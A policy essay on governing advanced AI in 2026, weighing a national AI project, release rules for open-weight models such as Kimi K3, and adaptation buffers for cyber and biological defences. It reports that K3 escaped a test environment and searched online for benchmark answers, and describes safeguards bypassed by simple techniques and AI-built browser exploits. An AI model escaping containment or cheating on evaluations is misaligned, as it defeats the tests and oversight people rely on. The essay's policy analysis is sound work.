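Merging the leading developers into one government project could reduce the number of places where an accident might happen. If three developers each run an independent 2 percent risk of losing control of a model, the chance of at least one accident is 5.9 percent. A single project with the same safety practices would run a 2 percent risk, so the merger would be safer unless it nearly tripled that risk. It might do so, because the project would have all three companies' chips and could train much larger models, and its staff would work in secret under pressure to beat China.

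A project that already has money, staff and a sense of mission may not slow down just because it has time to. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany wouldn't, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly all his colleagues stayed and finished the weapon.

The argument from democratic authority is that elected officials should decide how the country uses a technology this powerful. Hegseth made it against Anthropic, writing that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The argument is strong for military decisions, and Anthropic acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes them. But presidential control isn't the same as democratic control. In February and June the administration acted through social media posts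 and a letter, without asking Congress to vote on either decision. A national project would have a better claim to democratic authority if Congress had created it by law, set its purpose and could end its funding.

### The case against

The most serious objection to a national project is that it would concentrate power. Whoever directed it could control models far more capable than anyone else's, along with the police and the army. That person might want, for example, the two uses Anthropic refused. Mass surveillance can identify opponents, and autonomous weapons can replace soldiers who might refuse orders on grounds of conscience. At present, a president who wants either has to persuade or compel a company, and the dispute becomes public.

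Supporters can reply that a private company with superintelligence would be just as dangerous and that voters couldn't remove its chief executive. That is true if one company gets far ahead, but with three or four close competitors, none has that much power and the government can still regulate them all. Courts can also check the government, but only to a limited extent. Lin took 27 days to block the first orders temporarily and six months to reach a final judgment. The appeals court then deferred to the Pentagon on the other designation. A classified project could do a great deal in six months without anyone knowing enough to sue.

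A national project could also provoke other countries. China might reasonably see it as a bid for dominance and respond with sabotage or a larger project of its own. Supporters answer that a government can reassure a rival in ways a company can't, such as by inviting inspectors or agreeing to a joint limit. But those steps require openness, and secrecy is one of the project's main attractions, so an administration would have to decide early which it wanted more.

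The loss of talent may be easier to prevent. The Manhattan Project relied on refugees such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, so a secret project can employ foreigners if the government is willing. It might not be, because Klaus Fuchs, who passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union, was also a refugee. Persuading researchers to take part may be harder. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a court brief from employees of OpenAI and Google supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. People who opposed the government over one contract might resign rather than work for it on every model.

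*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven things a US project would need to achieve. It would have to build advanced AI, stay ahead of other countries, keep dangerous models away from terrorists and avoid a war. It would also have to prevent its own AI from becoming catastrophically misaligned, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and avoid an authoritarian seizure of power at home. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the chance of achieving all seven would be 21 percent.

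The conditions this strategy depends on aren't independent, and some work against each other. The closer a government-controlled project comes to a decisive advantage, the more reason a nuclear-armed rival has to attack before the project gains it. The institute considers controlling misaligned AI close to intractable on current trends and advises against the project.

Its list describes a project that aims to win. A more modest project could keep the most dangerous work in one guarded place while governments negotiated limits. It wouldn't need global dominance and would have less reason to hurry. But it would still need safe models, good security and protection against abuse by its own leaders, and a later president could change its purpose. Policy towards a single company reversed several times in 2026, which suggests that a national project would be a poor choice unless the law fixed its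 purpose and someone outside the executive could enforce it.

### Protections to arrange beforehand

Congress could amend the 2018 supply chain law so that openly refusing a contract term doesn't make a company a security risk. This would adopt Henderson's reading without waiting for the courts. The Pentagon could still drop a company that refused a term, and exclude one that hid a way to disable its product. Better contracts could also reduce the Pentagon's fear of a sudden shutdown, for example by guaranteeing six months of service after a disagreement while it moved to another model. But contracts alone are weak protection, because the dispute began when the Pentagon demanded new terms.

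Emergency controls on a model should have written criteria and an end date. If controls like those of June expired after 30 days unless a court or Congress extended them, the government could still act within an evening but would soon have to show its evidence. The rules could also exempt a developer's existing safety staff and named testers in allied countries, so that the order doesn't stop the people most likely to find out whether the danger is real.

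If the government buys shares in AI companies, it could hold non-voting shares through an agency that has no role in testing or licensing models. Congress separated similar roles in nuclear power in 1974, after years of complaints that the Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting the industry conflicted with its job of regulating it.

The same separation would matter more in a full national project. A safety body outside the project could have the legal power to halt a training run, its own security-cleared experts, and a duty to report to Congress. The law creating the project could also ban specified uses, such as mass surveillance of Americans, and protect staff who reported violations to the safety body. These measures would not stop a president determined to break the law, but the president would need more people to cooperate, some of whom would have a duty to object.

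Some of these protections take so long to set up that the work must start before a takeover looks likely. If clearance takes as long for outside auditors as it did for Anthropic, they will need about 18 months, while the June order took effect in hours. Under the timing rule of assumption-based planning, the current plan should therefore include their applications. The government could begin by clearing a few dozen independent safety researchers, who could also review redacted evidence from private companies if no national project ever came.

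Legislation is also slow, but Congress can draft it now and watch for events that would make it urgent, such as the government using the Defense Production Act to compel access to a model, gaining a veto over a developer's management, or ordering frontier training moved into classified facilities. By the time training is ordered into classified facilities, the people best able to object might already need permission to speak.

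## Safeguards and release rules for open-weight models

Export controls took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. Similar controls could not remove Kimi K3 from the market, because Moonshot AI published the model's weights on July 27.

Developers can build some safeguards into the weights, and governments can restrict which weights developers may publish. So far the built-in safeguards are weak. A release rule can work only if it covers every developer able to build an equivalent model.

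### Serving a model and publishing it

A company that serves a model itself sees every request and can look for misuse, close an abuser's account, quickly add a filter or withdraw the model. Moonshot can still do this with K3 on its own service, but it gave up that control everywhere else when it published the weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that the marketplace OpenRouter was already offering K3 from seven providers that day, most of them at Moonshot's price.

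| Protection | Moonshot's own service | Another company's service | A user's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for misuse | Yes | If the host chooses | No |
| Closing an abuser's account | Yes | If the host chooses | No |
| Adding filters | Yes | If the host chooses | If the user chooses |
| Replacing a faulty version | Yes | If the host installs the new one | If the user installs the new one |
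| Withdrawing the model | Yes | If the host agrees | No |

According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), K3 escaped from a test environment in August and searched online for a benchmark's answers. The developer of a closed model can correct such a fault for every user at once, but Moonshot can only publish a better model and hope that people switch.

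K3 is too large for most hobbyists to run. The published files take up 1.56 terabytes. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, which makes it cheaper to run, but a server normally has to keep all of them in memory. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a compatible Dell server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. At an assumed rent of five dollars per chip per hour, such a server would cost $960 a day, which a criminal gang could afford.

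K3's licence has stricter commercial terms than earlier Kimi licences. A company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over any twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot can ask for up to 30 percent of revenue, according to the Yicai article *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (吕, 2026). Moonshot could also use these agreements to require large hosts to monitor for misuse. But a licence does little against someone the developer can't find or sue. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese users put Meta's open-weight models to military use even though the licence prohibited it.

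### Testing K3 before the weights came out

K3's model card reports dozens of capability benchmarks but has no section on safety. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did some safety testing after Moonshot opened K3 to users on July 16. They published their joint results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before Moonshot published the weights.

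K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in two tests. The first was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The second test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, while the best models did so on 20 of the flaws.

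K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. If it succeeds 10 percent of the time, someone who tries ten more times has a 65 percent chance of at least one success. A company serving the model might close the account after the first attempt, but someone running it on a private server can keep trying. Each attempt used at most 100 million tokens (words or word fragments), which would cost no more than $1,500 at Moonshot's prices. The simulated network was small, weakly defended and unmonitored, so these odds don't apply to a well-run company's network.

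The testers ran only some of their usual tests, but a bigger limitation was that their results didn't show how capable K3 could become with further training. They had found it well behind the frontier in July. In October, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 had solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, while a version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5 percent.

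Few groups have Moonshot's staff, data and chips, but some states and rival companies do. A pre-release assessment should therefore estimate what a capable outsider could add to the model, because the developer can't undo the release once someone has added it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous information by removing it from the training data. If this works, users cannot get that information from the model by disabling its safeguards.

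The best public experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing documents with knowledge relevant to biological weapons from some models' training data. The filtered models knew much less about that subject but performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training.

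That is a large improvement on safeguards that fail within minutes, but the retraining was still modest. At six operations per parameter for each token, the largest attempt would take one H100 about nine hours. The experiment therefore shows that the filtered models resist an amateur with a small budget, but we learn little from it about whether they would resist a state laboratory. The models could also still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and nobody knows whether a model that large could work out the missing facts from ordinary science.

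Moonshot tried a version of this for hacking by removing material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before the open release. The released model solved 81 percent of the exploit tasks, compared with 90.5 percent without the filter. Further training had added 57.2 percentage points to K3's score, and the filter removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can find a flaw to repair it has most of the skills needed to exploit it. Moonshot also wanted K3.1 Pro to be very good at coding, and the model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding benchmark.

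Moonshot said it aimed not to extend what freely available models can do. By its own account it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. But an attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead. If each developer promises only not to release a model more dangerous than those already available, the least careful developer sets the limit for all of them.

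Outsiders also can't easily check a developer's claim that it filtered its training data. NVIDIA, which also distributes K3, lists the size of the model's training data as undisclosed. A regulator that wanted to rely on filtering would need to inspect the data or test the finished model.

### Training a model to resist changes

Another approach leaves the knowledge in the data and trains the model so that later changes won't bring dangerous behaviour back. A leading example is *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper by Tamirisa and colleagues. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker retraining the model, then adjusted the weights to make that retraining less effective. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model against more than two dozen kinds of retraining, the safeguards usually held, although the model lost some general knowledge.

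Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated those tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented at the same conference, and found that modest changes to the test conditions could defeat the protection. A defence against simulated attackers may fail against someone who behaves differently from the simulation. Developers can't repair weights after publishing them, so attackers have unlimited time to find such a gap.

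CAISI concluded in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist clever prompts. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which people adapted a model for harmless purposes and damaged its safety training without noticing.

Of the two methods, filtering has better evidence and should be required first, at least for biology. A developer has to decide whether to use it before the main training, which can be months before anyone knows how dangerous the model is.

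### Rules about what developers may publish

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness rather than a simple choice between open and closed. A developer would be allowed to release a model more openly if it showed that it had reduced the risks. They point out that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

A simple version might have three tiers. Anyone could download a model that stays harmless even after further training. The weights of a model that gives attackers modest help would go only to vetted laboratories and to hosts that monitor their customers. A model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra would stay on its developer's servers. K3 would probably have belonged in the middle tier in July. Researchers could then have studied it, though each additional recipient would have increased the risk of the weights leaking.

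Governments can also require a permit for each release, regulate the companies that host published models, or leave developers alone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against early restrictions in an open letter in July, saying that open weights spread the benefits of AI beyond a few companies. Nvidia has a financial interest because it sells the chips that run these models, but the concern about concentrated power is still reasonable.

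| Option | Conditions it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Every capable developer takes part, and tests anticipate later changes | One developer publishes anyway |
| Developer's licence | Courts can reach the users | Users are anonymous or abroad |
| Government permit | The government controls every capable developer | Another country allows an equivalent release |
| Hosting rules | Most users depend on a few hosts | Models become small enough to run at home |
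| No restriction | Models add little danger, or defences are ready first | A dangerous capability arrives before the defences |

Multipolarity weakens tiers and permits the most, because these rules restrict access to a capability only until the first developer outside them catches up. If an American law kept a model's weights private and a Chinese company published an equivalent model five months later, the law would have delayed access by five months. Withholding K3.1 Pro would not have delayed access to its level of hacking ability, as measured by Moonshot's own test, because DeepSeek's model scored higher.

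Five months may still help if defenders use the time. A rule that covers only some developers can also limit how many dangerous models are available and how capable the best one is. But these benefits are smaller than what proponents of banning dangerous releases usually have in mind. The reported exemption of open-weight models from American testing gives up even these benefits.

Hosting rules depend less on foreign cooperation. K3 is too large for most people's computers, so its ordinary users rely on hosting services, and a government can require the services in its territory to watch for misuse. This protection will weaken as smaller models match K3's capabilities.

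### Whether restrictions push use out of sight

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open weights could make AI less safe. If people lose access and get no supervised alternative, Gomes expects them to turn to unapproved tools, smuggled hardware and providers outside Western rules. Governments would then see less of what people do with AI, and the danger would not fall much.

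His evidence for this displacement comes mostly from other kinds of restriction. He cites a smuggling network that the US Justice Department broke up, which had moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. The case shows that buyers evade chip controls, but not what would happen if developers published fewer weights.

Gomes also cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent of 302 organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These employees were hiding their use from their employers, but the companies that run the tools could still see what the employees asked.

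His third piece of evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on their own computers, where no cloud company can monitor them. People can do this because developers publish the weights, so openness has already moved this activity to where cloud companies can't see it.

None of this compares misuse before and after a restriction on weights. Suppose a ban led 60 of every 100 misusers to switch to a hidden alternative and the rest to give up. If each of the 60 then did 1.5 times as much harm as before, total harm would fall by 10 percent. If each did twice as much, it would rise by 20 percent. A ban could therefore increase total harm, but someone running a downloaded model at home is already hidden, so it is hard to see why switching would make them twice as harmful.

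Gomes is more convincing about legitimate users. He cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 had the chips needed for AI. A hospital elsewhere can run a small published model on an ordinary server without sending its patients' records abroad. A ban would make it depend on a foreign company. Subsidised access to monitored cloud services would help such users and keep more of their activity visible, although it wouldn't give the hospital full control of its data. Any strict release rule should include similar support.

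Gomes would rather keep weights open and build controls into chips, so that people could verify what the chips were running. This would avoid having to stop every release, but the technology isn't ready, and K3 already runs on chips without it.

### Whether China will close its best models

Beijing's decisions about open weights now matter at least as much as Washington's. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads in Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, overtaking American models for the first time, according to 吕.

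The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed new limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a speech later that month Xi Jinping called both for openness and for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two, although many people read Xi's call for openness as settling the question.

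The companies kept releasing model weights. In August, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first model it had opened from its top "Max" line. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The evidence so far doesn't show Chinese developers closing their best models, but some are charging large commercial users instead.

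However, the state is gaining more say over releases. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Days later, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The proposed controls would cover transferring a model abroad but not letting foreigners use it through a Chinese company's website or app.

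If Beijing refused to register its most capable models, foreigners could still use them, and the Chinese companies would keep the power to monitor customers and close accounts. That would make misuse easier to stop, but foreign governments would have to rely on Chinese companies to act, and foreign testers could not examine the weights. Beijing would probably care most about China's own security, so it might approve a model that endangers other countries more than China.

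Open-weight releases wouldn't end if Chinese developers stopped making them. Meta has promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and the French company Mistral also releases open models. To end open releases, China and the United States would both have to restrict their developers, and Europe would have to do the same if its companies caught up.

The United States and China could start with a modest agreement to lengthen the delay that Moonshot already leaves between launching a model as a service and publishing its weights. That delay was eleven days for K3 and about the same for K3.1 Pro. The agreement could require at least 30 days, during which each country would invite the other's testers to examine the model. Neither side would need inspectors in data centres, because everyone can see when a company publishes weights. The weakness is that even one violation could not be undone,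 because published weights cannot be recalled.

### After the weights are public

Governments can still make a published model less convenient to misuse. They can ban hosts from offering it, as MacCarthy suggests, or order hosts within their territory to monitor its users. Monitoring is often better for a model like K3, because honest users keep their access. A ban makes more sense in the first hours after release, before many people have finished downloading the model's 1.56 terabytes.

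If a company builds a product on a modified model, courts can make it pay for the harm the model causes. Gomes notes that the EU's revised product liability law can apply to such companies, which gives them a reason to test their changes. Liability won't deter a criminal who has no product to sell and doesn't expect to be caught.

Officials can also keep testing a model after its release. People will retrain it and combine it with new tools, so results from the week of release soon go out of date. UK AISI and CAISI could repeat their July tests every few months on the most popular modified versions of K3 and warn network owners when one improves sharply.

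Pressure on the developer can still influence its next model. Moonshot curbed K3.1 Pro's hacking ability three months after government testers reported that K3's safeguards had failed to stop attacks. Nobody outside the company knows whether the report was the reason. The curbs were modest, but Moonshot added them before releasing the weights, the only time a developer can be sure that every copy will have them.

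## Preparing defences before capabilities spread

Release rules and built-in safeguards can delay wide access to dangerous models, but probably not for long. Another strategy is to assume that dangerous capabilities will spread and use the delay to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this delay an adaptation buffer. It starts when a dangerous capability first appears and ends when the capability is widely available. In between, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can still strengthen their defences.

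Whether the strategy works depends on how long the buffer lasts and how long the defences take to prepare. For hacking, the buffer is a few months and some defences take days, but most defences against biological weapons take years.

### Toner's argument

Toner accepts that advanced AI could help criminals or terrorists attack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons, that some of them will try, and that society isn't ready. But she disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that governments must therefore keep such models away from these groups indefinitely.

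Her main premise is that any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper to match, even as the best models cost more to train. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year. Secrecy could stop a capability from spreading despite low costs, but every capable developer, including those in China, would have to withhold its weights, and one release would be enough to end the secrecy.

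Toner also argues that lasting prevention would become invasive and ineffective. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, she writes, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Someone who expects an AI-assisted attack to kill millions might accept extensive surveillance to prevent it. But when she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many say they want open releases delayed by only a year or two. She supports delays too, as long as defenders use the time to prepare.

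Another premise is that models become dangerous once they reach a fixed level of ability, regardless of how they compare with the best models. A model that can help a novice shut down a power grid remains dangerous after better models exist. Critics reply that defenders can use the better models to stop attackers who have the older ones. Toner thinks this will work in some cases, but a new model doesn't protect a water company that hasn't installed any of the defences it recommends.

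Finally, the buffer has to be long enough to put working defences in place. Toner concedes that it might not be, especially if several threats arrive within a few years or if a new technique suddenly makes already-public models much better at hacking. Something close to the second case happened in 2026, when Moonshot's further training made Kimi K3 far better at hacking within about three months of its release.

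### How far open-weight models trail

The length of the buffer depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its general index. Tech Jack Solutions gives the 90 percent confidence interval as 7 to 11 points, or three and a half to five and a half months at two points a month.

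Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a separate index for hacking, built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a software flaw. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on this index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

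Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests in the summer, using 70 short tasks and longer attacks against simulated networks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the older GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated company network. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

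*How far behind are open models?* uses a different method and covers many subjects. It sets score thresholds on 17 benchmarks and counts the months between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open one.

| Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General capability index | 4 months |
| Cyber capability index | 6 to 7 months |
| 70 short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
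| Attack on a simulated company network | Just under 7 months |
| Public benchmarks in several subjects | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks in several subjects | 8 to 10 months |

Some of the variation comes from the questions. Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. This probably explains much of the difference between the public and private results. Private tests may make open models look worse than they are, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set them up badly.

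Sudden jumps at the frontier also affect the figures. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in February and its successor scores 130 in April. An open model that scores 125 in August is six months behind, because February's model is the newest closed model it can match. Five more points would cut its lag to four months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made a similar jump in hacking, arriving about seven months ahead of the trend (with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months).

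The four-month figure is an average over several models in early 2026, while the cyber figure describes one model later in the year. Open models are not always further behind in hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.2, released in June, resembled a model from December in general ability but a more recent one, from February, in hacking.

All these comparisons start from the day a closed model becomes public. If a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight equivalent appears in August, the measured lag is four months but the true lag is seven. Epoch AI cautions that unreleased models may make the real lag longer than its estimate, as Tech Jack Solutions notes. The extra three months help only if the developer warns defenders while the model is still private, because otherwise nobody outside the company knows what to prepare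 for.

The May figure may also be out of date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on the general index by November. The best score in April was about 159.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, which offered up to $100 million in usage credits. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

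Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the access quickly. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 over the previous fourteen months. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded across 21 well-known organisations in May was 262 percent above the 2025 level.

Mythos Preview may be only part of the reason Project Glasswing found so many flaws. The project also brought a surge in spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI systems.

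The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards and gave selected security partners early access (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). On that schedule, the weights came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The safeguards were weak, and simple techniques bypassed them between 64 and 100 percent of the time in tests by Fasano and colleagues.

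Whether GLM-5.3 is as good a hacker as Mythos Preview is less certain. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, while the newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). But Mythos Preview had already scored close to the maximum, so the test can't separate the strongest models. In October, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Counting Barry's six to seven months back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The buffer for Mythos Preview's level of hacking therefore lasted at least 143 days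 and may have continued into the autumn.

Predictions of immediate disaster have not come true. A few weeks after the release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He grew less sure in late October, after "Black October", a run of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his view but is "nervous about it".

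One of those flaws was in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. The security firm Wiz found it using AI, but attackers exploited it before the patch shipped. The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the fix, according to *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026). The episode is evidence for both sides, because AI helped defenders find a serious flaw but they could not fix it before attackers used it. Two months is also too short to show how much harm GLM-5.3 will do.

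### When a fix reveals the flaw

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the people who run the software install the fix. The fix can also help attackers, who can study it to work out what the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this danger on Firefox, whose developers publish fixes in its public source code before users receive them.

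Using only information public at the time, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and could steal files from someone who merely visited a web page. Attempts were limited to 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. No provider's safeguards stopped the work.

An attacker's first success could cost far more than $1,000, since Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole. They spent about as much on Google Chrome and failed to compromise it. An attacker would also have to get people to visit the page. Mozilla has since fixed another flaw that the most recent attacks relied on, so the next attack should be harder.

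Still, Firefox had been one of the main beneficiaries of early access to Mythos Preview. The 423 fixes in April removed many old flaws, but a delay remained between publishing a fix and delivering it.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix becomes public at a random point in the week and ships with the next release, it would wait three and a half days on average. About 71 percent of fixes would wait longer than 48 hours, and 93 percent longer than 12. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner.

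Many organisations then take much longer to install the patches. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, largely to protect people who update slowly. Hido Cohen, of the security firm Dream, saw an attacker build an exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and use it against government customers. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), he says most committees that approve patches don't even meet that quickly.

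Five months is ample time to install one update, but developers will keep finding and repairing flaws, and each repair starts another race. Defenders gain more from the buffer if they use it to change their routine, for example by turning on automatic updates and replacing machines that can't accept them. The experts Axios consulted in July expect a period in the next two to three years when attackers will be automating their work while defenders are still waiting to benefit from AI. A buffer of four to seven months could easily end before defenders see those benefits.

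Open-weight models can help close the gap, because a small organisation can run one cheaply on its own machines. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026)). On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for the closed Claude Opus 4.6, based on the developers' advertised prices. Attackers pay the same lower prices, and they don't need anyone's approval to use the flaws they find.

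### Why biology needs a longer buffer

A software company can copy a repair to every customer at almost no cost, but biological defences have to reach people and buildings one at a time. Toner suggests better vaccines, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment, wider disease monitoring and screening of DNA orders. She offers these as examples rather than a finished plan.

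The fastest major vaccine effort so far, against Covid-19, took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genome to the first Western authorisations. It drew on years of earlier research, and factories then had to produce billions of doses. Air filtration can protect people against an unknown virus, but building owners have to install it. If ventilation systems last fifteen years and owners upgrade the filters only when they replace the system, a third of buildings will have better filters after five years.

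DNA synthesis screening could be quicker to set up, because it is mostly software and paperwork. Companies that make DNA to order would check each sequence against known dangers and verify the customer. But a buyer refused by one company can try another, so screening needs nearly every supplier in the world to take part. The 2023 US executive order on AI included rules on screening, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

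The best experimental evidence suggests that AI had not given novices much practical help by mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

This result is reassuring about those models but does not rule out a moderate effect. If the trial had two equal groups and 10 percent of the unaided group succeeded, about 22 percent of the AI group would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. AI could therefore nearly double a novice's chances without producing a significant difference in a trial of this size.

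Later models are also much stronger. OpenAI's o3, from the first half of 2025, scores 147 on the general index, while Fable 5.2 scores 174. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, had passed o3 by April 2026, scoring about 152. Anyone can therefore download a model with more general ability than o3, though general ability is only a rough guide to how well a model can coach someone in a laboratory.

Toner argued that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create them. That warning came before the trial found no significant effect. Useful forecasts should come early like this, because they add to the buffer by letting defenders start before the capability exists. The timing rule of assumption-based planning implies that a defence that takes five years can't wait for a signpost that gives six months of warning,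 so governments should already be paying for vaccines, filters and screening.

### Who reaches the capability first

The strategy tolerates the spread of open weights better than most because it assumes they will spread. But it relies on a careful developer reaching each dangerous capability before a careless one does. In 2026 Anthropic developed a model with a new level of hacking ability and chose to warn people. If there are three leading developers and all of them would give such a warning, defenders always get one. If there are ten, each equally likely to be first, and only three would give a warning, defenders get one 30 percent of the time. An open-weight developer that reached a capability first and published immediately would leave defenders no time to prepare before it spread.

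The developer must also disclose what it has found. A state project might prefer to keep a hacking capability secret and use the flaws for spying. Defenders would then start preparing only when the capability leaked or a rival matched it. But disclosure also shows rivals what is possible, which may shorten the buffer, so companies sometimes announce a danger without the details, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with weaknesses in cryptography in December.

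Defenders then need access to the model or to its findings, and that access can depend on which country they are in. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with Chinese universities and security firms, which found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*. Some of the flaws were in Windows, macOS and Android, whose American makers can repair them only if someone in China reports them. Similarly, a European hospital depends on American companies for warnings about its own systems.

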